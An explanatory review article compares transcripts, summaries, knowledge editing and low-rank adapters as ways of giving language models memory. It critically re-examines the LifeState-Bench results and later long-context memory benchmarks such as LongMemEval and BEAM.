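# Giving language models memory through the context window or the weights: transcripts, summaries, knowledge edits and low-rank fine-tuning compared

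## Four ways to give a language model a memory

A large language model is a neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. By itself, a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so developers who want an assistant to remember its users have to add a memory. They can save information as text and give it to the model again later, or they can change the numbers inside the model so that it produces the right answer without the text.

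### Tokens, weights and the context window

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens make about 75 words.

The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that turn incoming tokens into a prediction. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting real text. In the process, the weights come to hold a great deal of factual knowledge, such as the capital of Portugal. Nobody enters this knowledge by hand. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for beginners, it is a side effect of learning to predict text. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, however many people use the model.

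The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the answer the model is producing. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A large window doesn't guarantee good recall, because accuracy gets worse as the window fills, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

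Inside the window, a mechanism by the name of attention moves information between tokens. For every token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query $q$ of the newest token with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that point, and the closeness of the match decides what share $a_j$ token $j$ gets:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

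Here $d$ is the length of the lists. The result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share. Suppose the window contains "The train leaves at nine" and the text ends with "So we depart at". A well-trained model gives the token "nine" a large share, which makes "nine" the likely next word.

Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, describe attention as a working memory that the model addresses by content. They also note that its computation grows with the square of the text's length. The model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of past tokens, systems store them in a key-value cache, which grows with the conversation.

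When the conversation ends, the system can throw the cache away, and the weights are unchanged. Much the same is true between two messages of a single conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface programmers use to connect their software to Claude is stateless, so the software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Programmers can even make up the earlier replies, and Claude will continue from them. OpenAI also describes its text generation requests as independent and stateless. Anthropic has a beta feature that stores the conversation on its side, but a stored thread expires five minutes after the last request.

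*Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) treats statelessness as a basic limit of the architecture. In its StuLife benchmark, a long series of tasks in which early actions affect later ones, the model starts each task with no history. Information carries over only if the model saves it with a tool such as a calendar and looks it up later. Zhoubian and colleagues list exceptions from research, including Titans, that change some of their own weights while they process text.

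### Parametric and non-parametric memory

Parametric memory is information stored in a model's weights (also called parameters), including any trained weights added to the model, which the model can use without the source text in its input. Non-parametric memory is stored outside the weights, usually as text, and is added to the input when a question requires it.

The terms "parametric memory" and "non-parametric memory" go back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) by Lewis, Perez and colleagues. They built a question-answering system whose parametric memory was BART-large, a language model with 400 million weights, and whose non-parametric memory was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. Two other networks turned the passages and the question into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content. The system picked the passages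 whose vectors best matched the question (five or ten of them during training) and attached each one to the question as plain text, and BART then generated the answer. The paper's introduction describes some earlier systems, including REALM, as hybrids of the two kinds of memory.

On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the better of the two open-book versions got 44.5% of answers exactly right. T5, a larger language model with 11 billion weights, answered closed book, meaning without any source text in its input, and got 34.5%, or 36.6% after extra specialised training.

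Lewis and colleagues also listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With an index of the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with an index of the 2018 Wikipedia, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy dropped to 12% in one direction and 4% in the other. The researchers could therefore update the answers by swapping the index, without changing the weights. An assistant similarly has to update what it remembers about a user who moves house.

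The two memories are hard to separate, however. Once BART had produced the first word of a Hemingway title, it could finish the title with little help from the passages. On Natural Questions, the system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. In a test of an added memory, a correct answer is weak evidence that the memory works if the model could have given the same answer before the memory was added.

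Wikipedia also differs from a record of past conversations. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, point out that a system with search or a very long window can still lack a reliable memory, since memory also requires decisions about what to save, when to update it and how to handle conflicting entries. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, draw a similar line for agents, which are models that use tools to act over many steps. They distinguish searching a fixed body of knowledge from keeping a record that grows out of the agent's own interactions. They concede that the line has blurred and that researchers on both sides claim some of the same systems.

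Surveys of the field mostly use the term "parametric" but disagree on what to call its opposite. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (2025) uses "non-parametric", *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) "textual", *Rethinking Memory in LLM based Agents* (2025) "contextual", and Hu and colleagues "token-level". *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides this category into the context window, which it treats as working memory, and an external store.

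Papers disagree about how to classify the key-value cache. Han and colleagues count it as parametric, while Hu and colleagues put it in a third class, latent memory. *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) excludes an ordinary cache from parametric memory because it is a by-product of processing tokens, not the output of a separate procedure. That seems the better choice for conversation histories, since the cache holds only what the model computed from text in its window. The disagreement doesn't affect saved transcripts and summaries, which are text, or edited weights and adapters, which are parametric.

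### Ana's three messages, stored four ways

Ana, an invented user, has three separate conversations with an assistant. In March she says she lives in Lisbon, in May that she has moved to Porto, and in June that she is allergic to peanuts. Later she opens a new conversation and asks for a restaurant near her home.

*If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of giving a model a history like this. Two keep the history as text, and two put it into weights. Each can be described by what the system writes, where it stores the record, and how the record gets back to the model.

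Direct concatenation saves the transcript unchanged in an ordinary file or database and later places the full text before the current question. The model then has to use attention to find the relevant part. Everything Ana said is kept, including dates and small talk. The model gets both "Lisbon" and "Porto" and has to work out from their order which one still holds. Zhang and colleagues name three drawbacks: computation grows quickly with length, a long enough history no longer fits, and how well a model uses a passage can depend on where it appears in the text.

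Summary memory replaces the transcript with a shorter text. A model writes the summary, and the system stores it as text and puts all of it before the next question. Assistants already do this within a single long conversation. When the context window is nearly full, the app asks Claude to summarize everything so far and continues from the summary, a step Anthropic calls compaction. Ana's summary might read "Lives in Porto, moved from Lisbon in May. Allergic to peanuts," or it might read "Recently moved to Porto and is settling in." The second fairly summarizes most of what she talked about but omits her allergy. The model has to choose what to keep before it receives the question.

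Retrieval is a selective form of the text route. The system saves every message, searches the collection when a question arrives, and puts only the best matches into the window, much as the 2020 system did with Wikipedia. A question about nuts should bring up the June message. A question about Ana's home might bring up the March message, the May message or both. If it brings up only the March message, the model will probably answer "Lisbon" and support the answer with a real quotation. Zhang and colleagues say this method depends mainly on how accurate the search is. They also describe a cruder filter, which keeps recent messages and drops old ones. That filter would work well for Ana's address but would fail once her allergy was the oldest thing she had mentioned.

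Knowledge editing changes a model's answers one fact at a time. An algorithm takes the fact as a short prompt and a target answer, such as "Ana lives in" and "Porto", and computes a small change, to the weights or to a module attached to the model, that makes the target the likely continuation. The fact doesn't have to be in the context window afterwards, because the question itself triggers the altered computation. Ana's history would take three edits: Lisbon in March, Porto replacing it in May, and her peanut allergy in June. The model would keep her current city and her allergy but lose the months and the fact that she moved, unless someone edited those in as well. Zhang and colleagues consider editing suitable for small adjustments and describe almost the same situation, in which a user always watched films at nine in the evening until a new job took up that hour.

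A developer makes a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter by ordinary training on a small scale. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a pair of small matrices whose product the model adds to one of its large ones. To write the memory, the developer trains on Ana's messages, or on questions and answers made from them. The adapter sits in a separate file, and the model uses the memory by running with the adapter attached. Hu and colleagues classify this as external parametric memory and say its advantage is that a developer can remove or replace the adapter without changing the base model. In Ana's case, the file would hold numbers that nobody can read as sentences. They would make "Porto" more likely after "Ana lives in", but they might do the same for "Lisbon", since the training text contains both and nothing in the procedure marks the older one as out of date.

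### What a memory has to do

Even three messages are enough to make six different demands on a memory:

- Exact recall. Ana mentioned the allergy in June, and it was peanuts, not nuts in general.
- Answers to rephrased questions. "Where does Ana live?" and "In which city does Ana pay her rent?" should get the same reply.
- Combining facts. A sensible restaurant tip needs both Porto and the peanuts.
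- Replacing outdated facts. From May on, her home is Porto. Ideally the system can still say where she lived in March.
- Leaving other knowledge intact. Porto must not become the home of everyone with the name Ana, and the capital of Portugal is still Lisbon.
- Cost. Writing, storing and reading the memory all take computation, storage or time.

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start from human memory for particular events and arrive at a somewhat different list. They want a memory that lasts, that the model can reason about explicitly, that forms after a single exposure, that is specific to one event, and that records when, where and why the event happened. They judge that methods that work within the context window fail only on lasting, while fine-tuning and knowledge editing last but fail on learning from a single exposure and on keeping the circumstances. These judgments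 come from their reading of the literature, not from testing all the methods in one experiment. They still fit Ana's case, because she tells the assistant about her allergy only once and the months are the first detail an edit drops.

The compute a memory requires depends on how often it is written and read. Text takes little compute to write and a lot to read, as Zhang and colleagues observe, and parametric memory is the reverse. If Ana's conversations total 10,000 tokens and she asks 100 questions, direct concatenation makes the model process a million tokens of old conversation, though a provider that reuses the cache can save part of that work. An adapter needs training once and then adds nothing to the length of the input. However, either kind of memory must be updated whenever Ana's facts change. A developer can add or delete a line of text, but a change to the weights is harder to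 localise, Han and colleagues note, and may require another edit or new training.

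## One model, four memories: the LifeState-Bench experiment

Fan and colleagues tested the four kinds of memory on plays instead of a user's conversations. In their benchmark, LifeState-Bench, a language model plays a character and, at the end of each episode, answers questions about who the character is, what has happened and how the character gets on with the others. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, was the only model tested with all four memories. It did best with the full script in its context window and worst with knowledge editing. The researchers conclude that non-parametric memory (in the context window) works significantly better than parametric memory (in the weights). Their table supports the ranking fairly well but not the size of the gap, and the paper omits much of what a reader would need to know about the two weight-based memories.

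### The scripts, the questions and the judge

One of the two scripts is *Hamlet*, with the characters' names replaced to make it harder for models to recognise. It has about 1,300 speeches, with an average of 66 per episode, which works out to about 20 episodes, the number of scenes in the play. The researchers generated the other script with Claude 3.5 Sonnet so that no model would have seen the story in training. It has 202 speeches and, by the same calculation, seven episodes.

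Each episode consists of a location, a time, some narration and the dialogue. For a character $r$ at episode $t$, the model's task is

$$Q(r,t) = \langle H(t),\, c(t),\, q(r,t) \rangle$$

where $H(t)$ is the history up to that point, $c(t)$ is the current scene and $q(r,t)$ is the question. The four memories differ in how $H(t)$ reaches the model. The definition of $c(t)$ is loose, since it may be the whole current episode or only a few recent exchanges. This matters because the questions come from the current episode, so a model that sees all of it could sometimes answer without any memory.

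The three types of question cover the character's identity, role and goals (self-awareness), events (factual memory), and changes in relationships between characters (relationship shift). Laertes, for example, leaves for France early in *Hamlet*, comes home after Hamlet kills his father, and forgives Hamlet when both are dying. He might be asked who he is and what he wants for self-awareness, where he went for factual memory, and how his attitude to Hamlet has changed for relationship shift.

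The researchers wrote most of the questions and reference answers themselves, 196 for *Hamlet* and 115 for the synthetic script. They preferred who, where and when questions because open-ended ones drew long answers, averaging 243 tokens. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 100. Fan and colleagues don't report how often this judge agreed with human graders. DeepSeek also makes DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, so the scores might be biased towards its style. That would distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between Llama's four memories.

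### How each memory reached Llama

For direct concatenation, the researchers placed all earlier episodes before the question as plain text. For summary memory, a GPT model from OpenAI condensed the episodes, and Llama received the summary with the current episode. The summaries therefore came from a different and probably stronger model, whereas an assistant running on Llama alone would have to write its own.

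Fan and colleagues used GRACE for knowledge editing. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Aging with GRACE* to correct a model's mistakes one after another. GRACE attaches a codebook, a list of trained corrections, to one layer of the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fan and colleagues incorrectly write that it alters the weights directly. The codebook still counts as parametric memory, but the editing scores are not evidence about methods that rewrite the model's weights.

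GRACE also needs each correction as an input paired with a desired output. Scenes from a play don't come in that form, so someone had to convert the episodes into pairs. The paper doesn't describe how they did this or how many pairs they made, although these choices probably determine most of the result.

The LoRA adapter is just as hard to judge. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on the past episodes, meaning that they trained the finished model further on them. They don't give the adapter's rank, the learning rate or the number of passes over the text. They also don't say whether they trained the adapter on the raw script or on questions and answers made from it, or whether they trained a new adapter for each episode or kept updating the same one. Their description would fit an adapter trained on the raw script once as well as one trained on hundreds of questions.

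The researchers also report no scores for Llama with no memory, so readers can't tell how many correct answers came from the current scene and how many from the model's prior knowledge of *Hamlet*.

### Llama's scores by type of question

| Script | Memory | Self-awareness | Factual memory | Relationship shift | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hamlet* | Knowledge editing | 67.3 | 43.7 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
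| *Hamlet* | LoRA adapter | 69.1 | 53.6 | 22.7 | 25.6 |
| *Hamlet* | Summary | 73.5 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
| *Hamlet* | Full text | 74.2 | 58.8 | 43.7 | 58.0 |
| Synthetic | Knowledge editing | 76.2 | 47.3 | 27.4 | 34.0 |
| Synthetic | LoRA adapter | 77.7 | 51.2 | 31.2 | 40.7 |
| Synthetic | Summary | 83.3 | 52.7 | 46.6 | 50.2 |
| Synthetic | Full text | 83.6 | 61.4 | 45.2 | 6.70 (probably 67.0) |

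The two text memories scored higher than the two parametric ones on every type of question and both scripts, but most of the gap came from questions about relationship shifts. On *Hamlet*, the adapter trailed full text by about 5 points each on self-awareness and facts, and by 21 on relationships. The adapter nearly matched the summary on facts, trailing by 0.6 points on *Hamlet* and 1.5 on the synthetic script. Based on these scores, a developer who only wanted Llama to remember events would have little reason to prefer the summary to the adapter.

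The high self-awareness scores are not very informative about memory. A character's name, role and aims are often clear from the current scene, so the model may hardly need earlier scenes. It is much harder to tell from a single scene how a relationship has changed.

In the table, summaries scored close to full text on relationship questions, 1.6 points lower on *Hamlet* and 1.4 points higher on the synthetic script. They fell further behind full text on factual questions, especially on the synthetic script, where the gap was 8.7 points. These results also contradict Fan and colleagues' remark that summaries do poorly on relationship shifts because they fail to capture complex changes.

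### The overall scores don't follow from the parts

A reader would expect the overall score to be an average of the three sub-scores, weighted by the number of questions of each type. It can't be. All four memories faced the same 196 *Hamlet* questions, so the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ would have to be the same in every row and add up to one. Between the summary row and the full-text row, self-awareness rises by 0.7, factual memory by 4.6 and relationship shift by 1.6. The overall score could then rise by at most

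$$0.7\,w_1 + 4.6\,w_2 + 1.6\,w_3 \le 4.6$$

but it rises by 11.0, from 47.0 to 58.0.

The editing row leads to the same conclusion. Its sub-scores are 67.3, 43.7 and 19.2, so its overall score could be as low as 21.9 only if relationship questions made up at least 89% of the total. With that weighting, full text could score no more than about 47 overall.

The researchers label the column "accuracy" but don't define it. It may be the share of answers that passed some mark on the judge's scale, which would lower the score of a memory that produces many half-right answers. Whatever the definition, parametric memory looks much worse in this column than in the sub-scores. If the three types were weighted equally, the *Hamlet* scores would be 43.4 for editing, 48.5 for the adapter, 56.6 for the summary and 58.9 for full text. The order stays the same, but the gap between editing and full text shrinks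 from 36 points to under 16.

The overall score of 6.70 for full text on the synthetic script almost certainly has a misplaced decimal point. Every other overall score in the table has one decimal place, as 67.0 would. A score of 6.70 would also put full text far below editing, even though full text beat editing on all three types of question, and would contradict the paper's conclusion.

### GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1

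Two larger models took the same test with only the text memories. GPT-4-turbo is a closed model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1 is an open model with 671 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Script | Model and memory | Self-awareness | Factual memory | Relationship shift | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hamlet* | GPT-4-turbo, summary | 84.6 | 62.7 | 54.5 | 66.1 |
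| *Hamlet* | GPT-4-turbo, full text | 84.3 | 62.3 | 54.2 | 65.9 |
| *Hamlet* | DeepSeek-R1, summary | 85.6 | 64.3 | 56.5 | 65.8 |
| *Hamlet* | DeepSeek-R1, full text | 86.4 | 63.3 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Synthetic | GPT-4-turbo, summary | 84.2 | 74.5 | 61.1 | 73.3 |
| Synthetic | GPT-4-turbo, full text | 85.4 | 75.5 | 62.9 | 75.6 |
| Synthetic | DeepSeek-R1, summary | 85.7 | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.5 |
| Synthetic | DeepSeek-R1, full text | 87.6 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 74.2 |

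Here the choice between summary and full text hardly mattered. The overall scores differ by at most 2.3 points, and on *Hamlet* GPT-4-turbo did marginally better with the summary. The 11-point advantage of full text is therefore a weaker argument for keeping the transcript than it looks, because it appears only with Llama, and only in the column that nobody can reconstruct. The larger models also scored much higher with a summary than Llama did. On factual questions about the synthetic script, GPT-4-turbo scored 74.5 with a summary and Llama scored 52.7. If both had the same summaries, much of Llama's difficulty was in using the text rather than in what the text left out.

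The experiment did not edit or fine-tune either of the larger models, so the evidence against parametric memory comes from a single small model, with one editing method and one adapter setup.

### Did the history ever outgrow the window?

Fan and colleagues warn that text memories may lose information when the history is longer than the context window. All three models have windows of 128,000 tokens. The paper doesn't give the length of the scripts in tokens, but its statistics suggest about 40,000, which would fit. It lists about 1,300 speeches with an average length of 125.5, or roughly 163,000 in total. The paper gives this length in words, which would mean more than 200,000 tokens, but the unit is probably characters, because *Hamlet* has only about 30,000 words. Both 163,000 characters and 30,000 words come to about 40,000 tokens.

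The whole play would thus fill about a third of the window. The synthetic script is far shorter, at most 25,000 tokens even if its lengths are in words. The full text almost certainly never had to be cut, and the full-text method works best under that condition. The experiment provides no evidence about a history too long for the window, where a developer has to summarise, search or write to the weights.

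### Leakage and the small number of questions

Replacing the names in *Hamlet* didn't fully disguise it. When the researchers restored the original names, the model could answer correctly without any context, and even with the new names some outputs revealed later parts of the plot. The *Hamlet* scores therefore partly measure how well a model already knows the play. All four versions of Llama started with that knowledge, so it doesn't explain the ranking by itself, although the full script might make the play easier to recognise than an adapter does. The synthetic script is better evidence because it shouldn't have this problem, and its sub-scores rank the four versions in nearly the same order.

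The small number of questions is a more serious limit. Suppose the overall score is the percentage of right answers and the questions are independent. A score of 47% on 196 questions then has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. The summary's 21-point lead over the adapter on *Hamlet* is far too large to be chance, but the adapter's 3.7-point lead over editing could easily be chance. The synthetic script has only 115 questions, so the margin of error for a difference between two scores is about 13 points, and even the summary's 9.5-point lead over the adapter falls within it. All the memory methods were tested on the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could detect smaller differences, but the researchers don't provide one.

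These margins are probably too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The standard method also failed on small benchmarks in which several questions shared one passage, as questions about one scene do.

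Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew many test sets from existing benchmarks and found that the effect of sharing a source depends on the material. Scores on sets of 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The effect was smaller for programming tasks, where the standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 tasks picked at random and 9.0 points for 40 tasks from two software projects. LifeState-Bench has one story per data set, so no statistical method can estimate from its 196 questions on *Hamlet* how much the scores would differ on another play.

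Fan and colleagues cite the low standard deviations in their table, mostly between 0.7 and 1.2, as a sign that the results are reliable. If each answer gets a score from 1 to 100, deviations that small can hardly be the spread between questions. They may be the spread between repeated runs, which would show that the same questions give similar results each time, but not that other questions would give similar results.

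### The decline over the episodes

Llama's scores on *Hamlet* generally fell over successive episodes, whichever memory it had, and fell most steeply with knowledge editing. The synthetic script showed a similar trend. The researchers attribute the steep fall to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge through later changes to the weights.

That explanation is doubtful, because scores also fell with full text, and later training can't erase text in the context window. Questions about late episodes may be harder because there is more history to search and the relationships have changed more often. To measure forgetting, the researchers would have had to repeat the questions about the first episode after storing each later one, but their questions follow the order of the story.

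Forgetting is an especially poor explanation for GRACE's low scores, because GRACE keeps its old corrections when it adds new ones. In tests on a similar model, LLaMA-2-7B, *WISE* (2024) reports that GRACE gave the right answer to 99% of the exact prompts it had stored after one edit, and 93% after 1,000 edits. On rephrased prompts, it was right 36% of the time after one edit and 8% after 1,000. If the benchmark's questions were worded differently from the prompts in the codebook, Llama may often have answered as if it had no codebook. The low editing scores would then come from failing to look up what was stored rather than from losing it.

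### Why relationships?

The paper doesn't explain why the adapter keeps up fairly well on facts but falls so far behind on relationships. One plausible reason is that relationship questions require the model to connect scenes that are far apart. To describe how Laertes came to hate Hamlet and then forgave him, the model has to connect the death of Laertes's father with the final duel. With the full text in the context window, the model can attend to both scenes at once. A summary may state the change in their relationship outright. Training on the script makes the model better at predicting each passage but doesn't require it to connect one passage with another.

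*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same invented facts either in its context or by fine-tuning. One set described fictional celebrities, always with the name before the description. When the test gave the description and asked for the name, the fine-tuned model scored near zero, while the model with the facts in context was almost always right. Context also had a large advantage when the model had to draw a conclusion from two statements. The advantage was smaller when the test only reworded facts the model had been given. These results resemble Llama's on *Hamlet*, although the tests used single facts and short chains of logic rather than a plot.

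Lampinen and colleagues also largely closed the gap. They had a model read the training documents in context and write out reversed statements and inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then often did as well as the model with the facts in context, and sometimes better. The training data for a *Hamlet* adapter could likewise include sentences that spell out what each character thinks of the others after each scene. Fan and colleagues don't mention any such additions. Their 21-point gap on relationships could therefore come from the limits of small adapters or from training on a script that never states the answers.

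## The full transcript in the context window

The full text did best in Fan and colleagues' experiment, where the longest history was about 40,000 tokens, a third of Llama's context window. A user's history can grow far past that, and studies from 2026 disagree about whether the full text still does best at those lengths. In some, a model with the whole transcript outperforms models with every other kind of memory. In another, a model answers fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly from the whole transcript but about two thirds from ten retrieved messages.

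### What 100,000 tokens cost

With direct concatenation, the model has to process the whole transcript before it can produce the first word of an answer, and attention has to match the question with the right message. If Ana asks whether a satay restaurant is a good idea, "peanuts" in her June message has to receive a large share of the attention, even though she doesn't mention nuts in her question.

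Length makes this harder, because the shares have to add up to one. Suppose the score $q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ of the relevant token is 10 higher than the score of each of $n$ other tokens. Its share is then

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n}$$

which is 69% with 10,000 other tokens and 18% with 100,000. A real model computes attention many times in parallel and can learn sharper matches, so these numbers only illustrate the direction.

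The key-value cache also takes up a lot of memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, meaning that every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token therefore needs

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

or 128 KiB, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A history of 100,000 tokens needs about 13 GB, nearly as much as the model's weights, which take up 16 GB at the same precision. The same history saved as plain text is only about 0.4 MB. A graphics processor with 80 GB of memory has room for the weights and the caches of four such users.

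Long histories also take longer to process. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, timed an open model on one such processor. The model took 8.7 seconds per question when given the full history, which averaged 95,700 tokens, and 1.0 second when given only ten retrieved messages.

Providers that reuse the cache charge less for text they have already processed. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) calculates that a history of 100,000 tokens costs 2.6 cents for the first question to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 0.36 cents for each later one. A memory that extracts short facts from the history costs more to set up but becomes cheaper after about ten questions.

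### Cut off, overlooked or misused

A wrong answer from a full transcript can have three causes. If the history is longer than the window, the software has to drop part of it, often the oldest part. If everything fits, the model may still overlook Ana's June message among thousands of others. Or it may find the right messages but misuse them, for example by answering "Lisbon" after finding both "Lisbon" and "Porto", or by miscounting the weeks between two events.

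A larger window solves only the problem of dropped text. Search can help with overlooked text and sometimes with dropped text. Neither helps much when a model has the right messages but combines them wrongly.

### From "lost in the middle" to 2026

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made it widely known that models overlook text in their context. The researchers gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to different positions. They also had models look up one entry in a long list of keys and values. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was worst when the answer was in the middle and better when it was near the beginning or the end, and no model did equally well at all positions.

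*HELMET* (2024) extended these tests to 128,000 tokens and found a different pattern. Models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and with long inputs they often found an answer in the middle more easily than one at the very start.

Simple lookup has since become easy for the leading models. In *LEAPS* (2026), commercial models came close to the maximum score on recall tests with 512,000 tokens of input, but their scores still varied on MRCR and GraphWalks. In MRCR, a model must reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation with many similar requests, and in GraphWalks it must trace connections through a long list of links (*TrajLong*, 2026).

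Task difficulty now seems to matter more than input length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The models did well on several of the easier tasks, but their scores fell sharply on harder versions. All three models now have newer successors.

*GraphNIAH* (2026) varied the length of the text instead. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% with 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens to read, so most of its errors can't come from the extra text. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 64% to 60% at the same lengths. Neither model's change is statistically significant, though a larger test might confirm Gemini's 11-point drop.

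### LongMemEval and BEAM

Those tests use graphs and hidden facts. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to an assistant's job because its 500 questions are about a user's past chats. They test recall of details, combining information from several conversations, detecting that a fact has changed, reasoning about dates, and identifying when the user never mentioned something. The user reveals the facts in passing, for example by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing a new car.

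LongMemEval hides the conversations relevant to each question among unrelated ones. Its standard version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens per question, and LongMemEval-M has about 1.5 million.

LongMemEval also reports results for models given only the relevant conversations, which helps separate the causes of failure. With the full history of LongMemEval-S instead, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 60.6%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B, the model in Fan and colleagues' experiment, fell from 71.0% to 45.4%. Llama missed 29% of the questions with only the relevant conversations, mostly because it misused the text, since it had the evidence and little else. The further loss of 26 points came mostly from overlooking text, since the full history fits in its window.

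Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, gave GPT-4o-mini both versions, but the longer one had to be cut to 128,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the history. The model's F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, fell from 11.5 on the shorter version to 5.7 on the longer one. With retrieval and a filter that removed irrelevant text, the score fell only from 21.1 to 18.1.

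Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, object that benchmarks made by stringing unrelated chats together are too easy, because the topic changes abruptly and the relevant part stands out. Their benchmark, BEAM, has 100 generated conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, each with one user and a continuous story. Each conversation has 20 questions covering ten abilities, including putting events in order and noticing that the user has contradicted an earlier statement. For most questions, a judge model scores each point that a good answer should contain as 0, 0.5 or 1, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were right.

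The table shows BEAM scores out of 100, first with the full transcript and then with five retrieved exchanges.

| Length in tokens | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-4-Maverick | Gemini-2.0-flash | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28.0 / 26.9 | 24.0 / 32.3 | 24.2 / 28.0 | 23.9 / 30.9 |
| 1 million | 19.3 / 28.5 | 25.9 / 30.7 | 19.9 / 27.1 | 19.1 / 30.2 |
| 10 million | 13.3 / 21.1 | 10.4 / 24.9 | 12.2 / 21.6 | 10.9 / 21.8 |

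Retrieval scored higher than the full transcript in every case but one, but at the shortest length much of its lead came from questions that have no answer in the conversation. Llama-4-Maverick scored 80 on these questions with retrieval and 20 with the full transcript. Without them, the model's 8-point gap at 100,000 tokens shrinks to under 3 points. On questions about a specific detail, Llama-4-Maverick did better with the full transcript at every length up to a million tokens.

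At 10 million tokens, the conversation was too long for any model's context window, so each model got only the most recent part that fit. Llama-4-Maverick's score for details then fell from 49 to 8, while with retrieval it fell only from 43 to 38. All four models are now old, but a newer model with a million-token window could still hold only a tenth of such a conversation.

### A full history that scored 22%

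The most unfavourable result for full transcripts comes from Zhou and colleagues' study of October 2026. They compared the full history with retrieval from the raw messages, and with six systems that rewrite the history as summaries, facts or linked notes. The answering model in the main test was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 30 billion weights. Here are its scores on LongMemEval-S and on BEAM's shortest conversations:

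| Input to the model | LongMemEval-S | BEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, at most 100,000 tokens | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| Ten retrieved user messages, small search model | 65.6 | 54.8 |
| Ten retrieved user messages, larger search model | 72.0 | 55.9 |
| Ten retrieved messages from either side, larger search model | 78.0 | 56.0 |

None of the six rewriting systems beat the best raw-message retrieval on either benchmark.

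The researchers limited the history to 100,000 tokens and dropped the oldest text when it was longer. They didn't repeat the test without the limit, so the exact effect of truncation on the low score is unknown. The effect on LongMemEval-S is probably a few points. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit measured that benchmark's histories at 95,000 to 104,000 tokens, so the limit would remove at most 4% of a history, although Qwen's tokenizer may split the text somewhat differently.

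Even Wu, Wang and colleagues' higher figure of 115,000 tokens would mean losing only 13% of the history. The relevant conversations are at random places in the history, so all the needed evidence would remain 87% of the time for a question that depends on one conversation, and about 66% of the time for a question that depends on three. Losses of that size can't lower a score from 66 to 22.

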